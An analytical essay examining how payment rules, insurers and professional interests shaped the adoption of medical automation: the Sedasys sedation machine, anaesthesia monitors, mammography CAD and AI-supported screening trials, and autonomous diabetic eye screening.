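Johnson & Johnson charged hospitals about $150 to $200 each time they used the machine. An anaesthetist generally cost between $600 and $2,000, according to The Robot Report's *Sedasys a robotic anesthesiologist*. A RAND study sponsored by Johnson & Johnson estimated that Americans spent more than $1 billion a year on sedation for colonoscopies (cited in Kaplan, 2013, *Robots vs. Anesthesiologists*).

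Hospitals and clinics paid for Sedasys, but patients' insurers normally paid the anaesthetist, separately from the fee for the procedure. If a hospital switched 1,000 patients a year from an anaesthetist charging $600 per patient to a machine costing $175 per patient, the insurers would save $600,000 and the hospital would spend an extra $175,000. Unless the insurers shared the savings, the hospital would be better off keeping the anaesthetist.

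Insurers could have changed this by refusing to cover an anaesthetist for healthy patients, or by paying hospitals extra to use the machine. Their earlier record suggests they were reluctant to confront anaesthetists. Payments to anaesthetists for colonoscopy sedation quadrupled between 2003 and 2009, according to a *New York Times* estimate that KevinMD cites.

A hospital that used midazolam had no anaesthetist's fee to save, so it had to recover the machine's cost by working faster. ProMedica Toledo Hospital did about 15 procedures a day in each colonoscopy room and hoped to add two or three. At $175 a patient, the machine would cost about $3,000 a day for 17 or 18 patients. Each extra procedure would have to bring in roughly $1,050 to $1,500 after its other costs, or a little less if the hospital also cut a nursing shift, as it was considering. That is possible, but harder than saving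 a $2,000 anaesthetist's fee.

The staffing condition made things worse for small clinics. A large hospital already has anaesthetists on site, but an endoscopy clinic might have to hire one to stand by. Seven of the eight trial sites were outpatient surgery or endoscopy centres. At the median salary of $277,000 that the Americus Times-Recorder gives, an anaesthetist costs about $1,100 per working day, which adds about $74 to each use of the machine if spread over 15 patients. The total would still be far below $600, but a clinic would have no financial reason to pay an anaesthetist to watch a machine when the same person could give the propofol and bill the insurer.

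### Reports from hospitals

The company launched Sedasys in October 2014. By May 2015 four American hospitals were using it, and AORN's *The Next-Generation Anesthesia Machines* later reported five. Michael Basista, a gastroenterologist at the Toledo hospital, said patients used to spend an hour or more in the recovery area, but with Sedasys they were ready to leave in about 15 minutes and most of the beds there were empty.

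That is a far bigger improvement than the trial's three or four minutes, but the trial timed only how long the sedation took to wear off. Basista was describing the whole stay, which also depends on when staff think a patient is fit to go home. His account is plausible, but he was an enthusiastic user at a hospital that was competing for colonoscopy patients. A study of discharge times at several hospitals would be much better evidence.

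Toledo was also an unusual customer because its anaesthetists had little colonoscopy income to lose. The hospital was so short of anaesthetists that Basista usually sedated patients with midazolam himself. Even there, the surgical services chief, Joseph Sferra, had to overcome staff objections before the hospital could bring in the machine.

### Why it failed

In March 2016 Johnson & Johnson announced that it would leave the Sedasys business to focus on faster-growing products. It was already restructuring its medical device division and cutting about 3,000 jobs. The restructuring probably explains the timing, but companies don't usually drop products that are selling well. An insider said sales had fallen short of expectations, according to *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* in Becker's ASC Review. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* also describes slow uptake.

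The anaesthetists' opposition certainly had some effect. A general fear of machines doesn't explain it well, because anaesthetists had readily adopted electronic monitors that didn't affect their fees. But they could block the machine only by influencing someone with the power to refuse it, and the FDA gave its own reasons for the rejection in 2010. Anaesthetists had more direct power inside hospitals after 2013. The FDA expected the company's contract with each hospital or clinic to require that an anaesthesia professional be on hand, so hospitals needed the cooperation of the people the machine would replace. An anaesthetics department could make adoption difficult without any national campaign.

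Some doctors and patients probably also wanted deeper sedation than Sedasys could provide. Many patients would rather be unconscious for a colonoscopy, which an anaesthetist can arrange, but Sedasys was approved only for minimal to moderate sedation. The doctors in the trial were much happier with Sedasys than with midazolam, but they weren't comparing it with sedation by an anaesthetist. Staff gave extra doses in three quarters of colonoscopies, which suggests that the machine's steady dose often wasn't enough.

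Payment and the staffing condition seem the most important explanations, because either would have discouraged even a hospital with no anaesthetists' income to protect. Sales abroad support this view. Europe and Canada approved Sedasys in 2010, three years before the United States, yet Johnson & Johnson still decided the business was not worth keeping. If American anaesthetists had been the only obstacle, the machine should have sold better elsewhere, although the company may not have tried hard to sell it there.

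Lost income therefore seems to have played a smaller role than the headlines about robots and anaesthetists implied, but not a negligible one. Insurers never tested this. If they had stopped paying for anaesthetists in routine colonoscopies while the staffing condition stayed in place, a jump in sales would have shown that payment was the main obstacle.

### Sedation since 2016

No direct successor to Sedasys appears to have come into routine use by 2026. Research on automated sedation continues, but much of it is at an early stage. Science News' *A brain-monitoring device may one day take the guesswork out of anesthesia* describes a system that kept two macaques sedated for 125 minutes by adjusting the dose according to their brain activity.

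A computer aid called ENDOANGEL has progressed further in patient testing. In a randomised trial, *Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system*, patients woke and recovered sooner with it, and fewer had complications. It is designed to improve the quality of anaesthesia during endoscopy, so anaesthetists have much less reason to resist it than they had to resist Sedasys.

Some hospitals have sedated patients without the machine or an anaesthetist. *Endoscopist-Directed Propofol as an Adjunct to Standard Sedation* covers 4,930 patients at a Montreal hospital between 2004 and 2012, where seven gastroenterologists performed the procedures and no anaesthetist gave the propofol. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection*, a more recent study of 454 long bowel procedures, describes a similar arrangement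 in which a second doctor and a nurse managed the sedation. The gastroenterologists had to attend a lecture by an anaesthetist and pass a test, and the hospital's chief of anaesthesiology approved and oversaw the programme.

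## Anaesthesia monitoring: standards and insurers on the same side

A generation before Sedasys, American anaesthetists adopted two other machines, the pulse oximeter and the carbon dioxide monitor, within a few years and then helped make them compulsory. These monitors warn that a patient is short of oxygen or is not breathing properly. No large trial had shown that either one saved lives, but both promised to lower anaesthetists' insurance bills, and both still needed someone in the room to act on the warning.

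### Accidents and insurance bills

Patients under general anaesthesia often cannot breathe for themselves, and a few minutes without oxygen can kill them or damage the brain. In the early 1980s some anaesthetists checked the patient and the equipment every five minutes or so and did a crossword in between. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that a few left the room while a ventilator ran. John Eichhorn, a Harvard anaesthetist, helped to write the rules that forbade this.

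In some of the worst accidents, the anaesthetist put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe and did not notice. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) examined 1,541 malpractice claims and found that 34 per cent involved breathing problems. In 85 per cent of those, the patient died or suffered brain damage. The median payment was $200,000.

In April 1982 an ABC television programme told Americans that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia that year. Ellison Pierce (2007) recalls in *Looking Back* that one patient it featured was in a coma because an anaesthetist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide. Pierce was about to become president of the anaesthetists' professional body, the ASA. Eichhorn (2024) reports in *APSF 2023 Pierce Memorial Lecture Relates Anesthesia Monitoring and Technology* that Pierce already cared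 about the problem, partly because a friend's daughter had died after a breathing tube went into her gullet during dental surgery and nobody noticed.

Anaesthetists paid for such accidents through their premiums, which were five times those of the doctors with the lowest risk. In a national study from the 1970s, anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5 per cent of malpractice claims but 11 per cent of their cost (Pierce, 1989, *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*).

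### What the two monitors measure

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light than oxygen-poor blood, so the device can estimate what share of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. It measures only the part of the signal that changes with each heartbeat, which comes from blood in the arteries.

A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out. The body produces carbon dioxide constantly, so the reading should rise with every breath out. If the breathing tube is in the gullet, the capnograph shows little or none within a few breaths. An oximeter may take minutes to reveal the same mistake, because the patient's lungs and blood still hold some oxygen.

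### From Harvard to a national standard

Harvard's teaching hospitals had their own malpractice insurer, which told the nine heads of anaesthesia that their departments cost too much. Anaesthetists made up 3 per cent of the doctors it covered, but claims against them accounted for 12 per cent of its payouts. A committee under Eichhorn read every anaesthesia claim from 1976 to 1984 and found that most of the catastrophes began with an unnoticed breathing problem.

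The hospitals adopted minimum standards in 1985. An anaesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and display the heart's electrical activity continuously. The standards also required an alarm that sounded if the ventilator came disconnected, a device to measure oxygen in the breathing circuit, and continuous checks on breathing and circulation. *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring?* (Gravenstein, 1986) reprinted the rules, which let anaesthetists choose how to make those continuous checks. They could use a capnograph, or they could watch the breathing bag and keep a finger on the pulse.

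*Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), by Eichhorn and colleagues, described the rules as affordable and expressed hope that they would help counter "explosive increases" in malpractice costs. The committee had expected resistance and reported none, though Eichhorn later recalled that adoption took "some convincing". A summary of the paper, *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), warned that if doctors did not act first, outsiders who wanted to control the cost and quality of care might impose their own rules.

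The ASA adopted similar national standards in October 1986. It only "encouraged" oximetry and capnography, because its committee thought it impractical to demand such expensive equipment and doubted that manufacturers could supply enough, according to *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987). Pierce predicted that every operating room in the country would have an oximeter by the end of 1988. The society made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography some years later, so its rules mostly followed what members were already doing.

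Both groups deliberately wrote standards rather than guidelines. An anaesthetist who ignored them and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court, which gave reluctant anaesthetists a strong reason to comply.

### Who got the discount and who bought the machines

A state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts, the Joint Underwriting Association, went further than the society. In 1987 it agreed to give anaesthetists a discount of 15 to 20 per cent if they followed the ASA standards and also used oximetry and capnography where appropriate. It then cut their risk rating as well. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, gives the premiums for one common type of policy:

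| Policy year | Risk rating | Premium | After 20% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rating | 5.0 | $24,268 | None |
| From July 1988 | 4.0 | $20,210 | $16,168 |
| From July 1989 | 3.5 | $20,088 | $16,070 |
| From July 1990 | 3.0 | $17,219 | $13,775 |

An anaesthetist who took part therefore paid 43 per cent less by 1990. The figures imply that the premium for the lowest-risk doctors rose by about 18 per cent over the same period, so this was not a general price cut. By then, insurers in Texas, Kansas and Wisconsin were offering anaesthetists discounts of up to 25 per cent for following standards, and one in Louisiana had made oximeters a condition of cover. *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses* (Holzer, 1989) reports that premiums at Harvard fell by 33 per cent in 1989 alone. Eichhorn reports a fall of 66 per cent there between 1986 and 1991.

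The discounts' effect on what anaesthetists did is harder to determine. Several insurers introduced them in 1989 or 1990, when oximeters were already common, and probably rewarded many doctors for something they would have done anyway. An effect is more likely in Massachusetts, because its insurer asked for the devices two years before the ASA required them.

New Jersey's state society of anaesthetists began campaigning for compulsory monitoring in December 1984, but organisations that might have been expected to help held back. Two large insurers were reluctant to write standards into their policies, and the hospital association later protested about the cost of new machines and monitors. The society turned to the state health department, which made the standards part of hospital licensing in 1989. *New Jersey Enacts Anesthesia Standards* (Moss, 1989) describes the campaign, which Ervin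 Moss led.

The rule required both oximetry and capnography. Only five of the first 31 hospitals that an equipment maker surveyed would have met it. Some administrators delayed orders, hoping for state money, and a few told their anaesthetists to buy the equipment themselves. The society refused, arguing that surgeons do not buy their own instruments. *The New Jersey Experience* (Moss, 1996) reports that hospitals eventually replaced about 250 of the state's 500 anaesthesia machines, and lists lower premiums among the society's aims. In early 1990 the two insurers cut anaesthetists' basic premiums by 14 and 18 per cent, according to *Insurance Premiums Cut in New Jersey* (Moss, 1990).

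Money seems to have shaped these positions. Hospitals hesitated to adopt the equipment because they paid for much of it, while anaesthetists campaigned for it because their insurance premiums fell. Hospitals also had to buy the Sedasys machine, although the savings went largely to others.

### A trial of 20,802 patients

Danish researchers tested pulse oximetry after American anaesthetists had already made it compulsory. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not, both during the operation and in the recovery room. The main results appear in Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*:

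| | With oximeter | Without oximeter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

The first row mainly shows how much staff miss without an oximeter. Staff who had one responded to its readings by giving more oxygen and more of a drug that reverses opioids. A smaller Danish trial recorded oxygen levels in everyone but hid half the patients' readings from staff. Low oxygen in the recovery room was 1.5 to 3 times as common among patients whose readings were hidden. But in the large trial, better detection did not lead to fewer complications or deaths. Fewer patients with an oximeter showed signs of a heart short of oxygen (12 against 26), though the trial compared many outcomes, so one such difference could easily arise by chance.

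Pedersen and colleagues reviewed five trials with a total of 22,992 patients and found no evidence that oximetry improved the outcome of anaesthesia. Their review adds little to the Danish result, because about 90 per cent of those patients came from the Danish trial.

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5 to 8 per cent, so oximeters probably do not prevent many ordinary complications. It was far too small to show whether they prevent rare disasters, because only seven deaths, about one in 3,000 patients, might have been due to the anaesthetic. A trial would need roughly 280,000 patients to show reliably that oximeters halved a rate that low. Denmark also had high standards of care, and oximeters may do more good where staff are fewer or less well trained.

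### Why anaesthetists believed in the monitors

By the time the Danish researchers reported their results in 1991, American anaesthetists had made up their minds, because they could see how the devices would have prevented accidents they knew about. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) describes a review of 1,175 malpractice claims by anaesthetists. The reviewers judged that extra monitoring could have prevented 31.5 per cent of the injuries for which they had enough information. They thought that an oximeter and a capnograph together might have prevented 93 per cent of those preventable injuries, for which payments were 11 times as high as for the rest.

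These judgements are weaker than they look, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended and could easily suppose that an alarm would have sounded and that someone would have responded correctly. Still, they explain why insurers were so interested. If the ratio of 11 to 1 holds for average payments, the injuries judged preventable accounted for more than 80 per cent of the money paid out.

Anaesthetists' personal experience also mattered. In a survey during the Danish trial, 18 per cent said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event or complication, and 80 per cent felt more secure using one. Some of those who reported avoiding an event were probably right, but others may have corrected a low reading that would not have led to harm.

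Eichhorn considers the fall in premiums probably the best evidence that monitoring worked, since insurers would not lower prices without a financial reason. According to Pierce, major claims for oxygen shortage at the Massachusetts insurer fell from 27 in the 18 months before the end of 1986 to none in 1988. Turpin gives an earlier average of six to eight a year, so the two must have counted differently, but both report none in 1988.

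The fall in premiums is weaker evidence than Eichhorn suggests, because the insurer planned it without waiting for results. In September 1987, two months after the Massachusetts programme began, the insurer was already planning to lower the rating to 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 over the next three years, according to APSF's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987). It made the cuts as planned, though it could have changed course if claims had stayed high.

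### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

Anaesthesia was becoming safer before the standards. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* cites estimates of about 5,000 American deaths a year in the 1970s and half that in the 1980s, the later figure from a 1985 report. APSF's *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* reports that the insurer St. Paul lowered anaesthetists' rating from 5.0 to 4.0 in July 1985 because claims had already become less frequent. Better training, safer drugs and alarm over the 1982 broadcast could all have contributed.

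Harvard's own record cannot separate these causes. Islam and Auerbach report 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in about a million cases between 1976 and 1988, eight of them judged preventable. Seven of those eight happened in the nine and a half years before the standards, and one happened afterwards. At the earlier rate, Harvard would have expected two or three in the later period, so the drop to one could easily be due to chance.

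Even if Harvard's standards did prevent accidents, oximetry and capnography may not have been the main reason. The last preventable accident happened in August 1985, when both were still optional. The requirement to stay in the room and watch continuously, along with the ventilator alarm, may have mattered more. Eichhorn himself stresses that the standards' main purpose was to change behaviour.

### The contrast with Sedasys

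When the ASA made oximetry compulsory in 1989, no large trial supported the decision. Sedasys was later tested in a randomised trial, and the society still thought the evidence too weak. In both cases the measured benefit was better oxygen levels, with no proof of fewer deaths. Anaesthetists quickly accepted oximeters, which lowered their costs and left their work intact, and opposed Sedasys, which threatened their fees, although the evidence for oximeters was no stronger.

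The first ASA standard required qualified anaesthesia staff to be present throughout, which also protected their work. It was still a reasonable rule, since patients had died when nobody was watching. Not every anaesthetist wanted to cover more areas. When New Jersey's rule extended monitoring to endoscopy rooms, many heads of department complained about "unwanted and unrewarded involvement" there.

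Anaesthetists can also give a good reason for treating the machines differently. If an oximeter fails, the patient still has an anaesthetist, and a false alarm usually causes only a moment's distraction, though frequent alarms can become a nuisance. In one intensive care study that Islam and Auerbach cite, alarms sounded every 37 minutes and 72 per cent led to no change in treatment. A machine that gives propofol, by contrast, can itself cause the emergency, and the person best trained to deal with it may be in another room. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before replacing a trained person than before giving that person another instrument. But the ASA, whose members stood to lose income, was poorly placed to decide alone how much stronger that evidence should be.

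## Computer reading of mammograms and eye scans: what payment rules do

American radiologists adopted software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) before anyone had shown that it helped in ordinary screening. Large studies then found no benefit, but most clinics kept using it. Medicare, the public insurer for Americans over 65, paid clinics extra each time they used it. Newer AI software has done much better in a large Swedish trial, yet by late 2026 many public screening programmes were still testing or considering it.

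### Computer-aided detection

With computer-aided detection, a radiologist reads a mammogram and then looks again at any spots the software has marked. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, after promising tests on selected sets of mammograms. Cancer was far more common in those sets than in ordinary screening, where about 5 women in 1,000 have it and nearly every mark is therefore a false alarm. The most optimistic estimate considered in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) is that, for every 1,000 women screened, the software would find one extra cancer and put 2,000 to 4,000 marks on harmless tissue.

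In 2001 radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) software for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Ridley's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* reports that use among Medicare patients grew by 91 per cent between 2004 and 2008. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per mammogram for the software, and many private insurers paid more than $20. A clinic that read 10,000 mammograms a year could therefore collect about $70,000 to $200,000 a year for using it.

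Clinics probably had other reasons besides payment to adopt the software. They were switching from film to digital mammograms in the same years, which made the software much easier to run. Radiologists may also have wanted protection against lawsuits over missed cancers. But neither reason required proof that the software worked, and the extra fee covered the cost of adopting it without that proof.

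The first large test in ordinary clinics covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven installed the software during that time. Lehman and colleagues later compared 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women. Most of the mammograms were read with the software and the rest without it. The table gives sensitivity, the share of cancers the reading caught (called recall in document review), and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

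| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before installing it | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| Same facilities, afterwards | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues, without software | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| Lehman and colleagues, with software | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |

The fall in specificity at the seven facilities was statistically significant, but neither difference in sensitivity was. Those facilities called back about 31 more women per 1,000 for further tests and did about 20 per cent more biopsies, but found almost the same number of cancers. A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found a smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9 to 91.4 per cent, and no change in sensitivity.

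Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time. These radiologists caught 89.6 per cent of cancers without it and 83.3 per cent with it. They may have passed too quickly over tumours that the software had left unmarked, as radiologists had done in an earlier experiment. Lehman and colleagues warned against relying on this result because it came from a subgroup, and radiologists may have saved the software for harder cases. Still, computer-aided detection was not a validated method by 2015, and it cost American patients and insurers more than $400 million a year.

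### The end of the separate payment

The studies had little effect on clinics. Radiology Business reports that 91.4 per cent of American facilities with digital equipment used the software in 2008, 90.2 per cent in 2011 and 92.3 per cent in 2016. In a 2015 commentary, Joshua Fenton, a doctor at the University of California, Davis, argued that Medicare should stop covering the software. The Hospitalist published an adaptation of the commentary as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

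Medicare took a milder course. On 1 January 2017, new mammogram codes that included computer-aided detection replaced the separate billing codes for it, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). Medicare raised the basic mammogram fee at the same time, as AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?* explains. Clinics no longer earned extra for running the software, but they could keep using it and still receive the higher basic fee.

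This should have been a good test of whether payment had kept the software in use, but the facility counts end in 2016 and there seems to be no comparable series for later years. Even a sharp fall would be hard to interpret, because clinics soon began replacing the old software with newer AI products. The record shows that use rose steeply after Medicare raised the fee and that bad results did not reduce it while the fee lasted, but not what clinics did after the fee ended.

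### The Swedish trial

The newer software is trained on large collections of mammograms and scores each examination for cancer risk. A screening programme can use the score to decide how many people should read the examination. In most of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, and discussion or a third reader settles disagreements.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, as older software had done.

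In an early safety check of the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. They called back 2.2 per cent of women, compared with 2.0 per cent without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the whole trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 per cent, and did 44 per cent less reading.

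Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, so finding more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the results in January.

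| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. They succeeded, because the results are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The 12 per cent fall they observed could easily be due to chance, but the improvement in sensitivity probably isn't. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial, and the software's maker did not.

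The MASAI trial validated AI-supported reading, at least with this software and in Swedish conditions. A 44 per cent reduction means 112,000 readings per 100,000 women instead of 200,000. The reduction in hours is probably smaller, because the examinations that still need two radiologists are presumably slower to read than average. No trial has yet shown whether AI reading reduces deaths from breast cancer.

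### Which programmes have adopted it

A few public programmes began using AI before the final results. Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, started in late 2021 to use it to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Cancer detection rose by 17 per cent, the amount of reading fell by 34 per cent and false alarms fell by 32 per cent. These figures, which also appear in the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, come from a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023.

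German screening centres have tried AI on a large scale, but the national programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A centre that follows this rule can use AI to help its radiologists, but it cannot copy the part of MASAI that accounted for most of the reduction in work.

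Britain decided to run its own trial, EDITH, which the government announced in February 2025. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April as the starting date, but recruitment began in late 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the National Health Service (NHS) will invite nearly 700,000 women over three years, at a cost of £10 million.

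EDITH will assign whole clinic days at about 30 centres to one of three methods. On some days two people will read each mammogram, as usual. On others AI will either replace the second reader or sort mammograms into those that need one reader and those that need two. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), defines success as finding one more cancer per 1,000 women while calling back no more than two extra women per 1,000. The NHS also wants to know what each method costs, which AI product works best with which X-ray machine, and whether accuracy varies with age, ethnicity or breast density.

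Those are sensible questions. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 to 24 months and England every three years, so a missed tumour in England has longer to grow. MASAI also tested only one product. But if recruitment lasts three years, it will end in late 2029, and measuring interval cancers will take at least three more years of follow-up. England screens about two million women a year. If AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women there, as it did in Sweden, then each year of waiting would leave about 2,800 cancers unfound that screening could have caught, though some would never have caused harm.

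Ireland is at an earlier stage. Its health service is "exploring" AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers mainly take the X-rays, so software that reads them would do little to relieve that shortage.

### Radiologists' reasons for caution

Radiologists have already seen one product win approval on selected cases and then fail in ordinary clinics. That was a very good reason for scepticism before MASAI, but it is weaker now because the trial took place in a working screening programme and the AI group had higher sensitivity with no loss of specificity. If Swedish radiologists relied too heavily on the software, the harm did not outweigh the benefits.

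Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, is a more serious concern. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening than the other group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 64 or so might have turned up at the next screening, years later, or never. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and cites this as a sign of real benefit. This is encouraging, but a small tumour that hasn't spread may also be slow-growing. EDITH will provide a better check by measuring how many cancers are found at the next round of screening. If AI merely found dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the same women then.

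Software also changes after a trial ends. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in the MASAI trial with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score, 10, to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. Both versions gave that score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The update seems to have helped, but the next one might not, and a score of 10 may not mean the same thing in each version. A screening programme could test each update on old mammograms with known outcomes instead of repeating a trial of 100,000 women.

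The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, has welcomed EDITH but says AI will not fix the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*). The College has an interest in more posts for its members, but it is right about the timing, since results are years away. Radiologists also examine the women who are called back and take biopsies, and AI may add slightly to that work. If each reading takes a minute and each extra examination an hour, MASAI's reduction in reading would save nearly 1,500 hours per 100,000 women, and the 200 extra call-backs implied by its early figures would use up 200 of those hours. The saving would still be large, but it would not fill a specialist vacancy in a biopsy clinic.

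Most of these radiologists work for public programmes and would lose no fees to AI, so their caution is good evidence that the doubts are sincere, though not that every programme needs its own trial before starting.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before a patient notices anything wrong, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, which many Americans with diabetes miss. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that uses photographs of the retinas to determine whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. An assistant in an ordinary doctor's office takes the photographs, and the software returns a result within minutes, without any doctor looking at the images.

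The company behind IDx-DR tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The trial checked the system's results against expert graders' readings of more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would catch about 174 and send about 74 people without it to a specialist unnecessarily. The trial did not compare the system with the eye doctors who normally examine such patients. Michael Abràmoff, who led the trial, had founded the company.

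The American Medical Association, which maintains the country's billing codes, introduced one for autonomous eye screening in 2021, and Medicare set a national price of about $45 the following year. Yet researchers who searched about 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 found only about 15,000 for this kind of screening. Nearly 30 million Americans had a diabetes diagnosis, so autonomous screening was reaching very few of them, even allowing for patients the claims did not cover. Use has probably grown since.

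A payment of $45 thus led to much less adoption than the $7 that Medicare paid for computer-aided detection, probably because mammography clinics already had the X-rays and a radiologist and could add the software with little extra work. A primary care clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and fit another step into the visit. Suppose the camera costs $15,000 and the software company charges $25 a scan. The clinic keeps $20 from each payment, so it needs 750 scans to recover the cost of the camera, before paying any staff. That would take five years for a doctor who screens 150 patients a year, but a hospital group with thousands of diabetic patients could do it in months.

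Fear of losing income explains little here. Eye specialists might lose some routine examinations, but they don't decide what primary care clinics buy, and they gain referrals from the system for patients who need treatment. The clinics would have gained a new source of income. The extra work fell on people who got little of the benefit, as with the Leeds diagnosis program.

Scotland's public eye screening programme has used software since the early 2010s to pick out images with no sign of disease, so people grade only the rest. The programme already photographed patients' eyes and paid the graders, so it could keep any money the software saved.

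### Opposite incentives in America and Europe

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and collects a fee for it. Federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, so AI can only supplement that reading, at extra cost. RadNet, a chain of American imaging centres, has charged women about $40 for an AI check on top of the ordinary mammogram. Clinics have good reason to sell this check whether or not it finds many more cancers, but little reason to want a system that would let insurers pay for less of a radiologist's time.

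European programmes have the opposite incentive. They pay two readers, often on salaries, and a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. If AI replaces half the reading, the programme keeps the savings without radiologists losing their jobs. The British health department hopes that success in the EDITH trial would free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists to see more patients, IET's *NHS launches major trial to test AI in early breast cancer detection* reports. The places that have let AI replace a second reader are public programmes in Europe, as one would expect from these incentives.

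But adoption was slow even with the right incentive. Fiona Gilbert, who now co-leads EDITH, led an earlier British trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). One reader using the older software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The single reader called back slightly more women, 3.9 per cent against 3.4. The NHS kept two readers, although it had no fees to protect and could have saved nearly half its reading time.

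Britain had reasons to hesitate over the software. Most of its clinics still used film, which they would have had to scan before the software could read it, and the American results were already discouraging. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a Swedish review (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012), found too little evidence to say whether one reader with the software was as accurate as two readers. American clinics had the same evidence but received an extra fee for every scan, and by 2012 they were using the software on most of their patients.

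## When courts overrule an industry: negligence and antitrust law

A small fee was enough to spread mammography software that showed no benefit in ordinary screening. American courts can instead promote good methods by making it expensive to neglect or obstruct them. Under negligence law, an injured person can collect damages from someone who failed to take a reasonable precaution. Under antitrust law, which protects competition, a company whose rivals agreed to keep its product off the market can sue them for three times its losses.

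### The tugs without working radios

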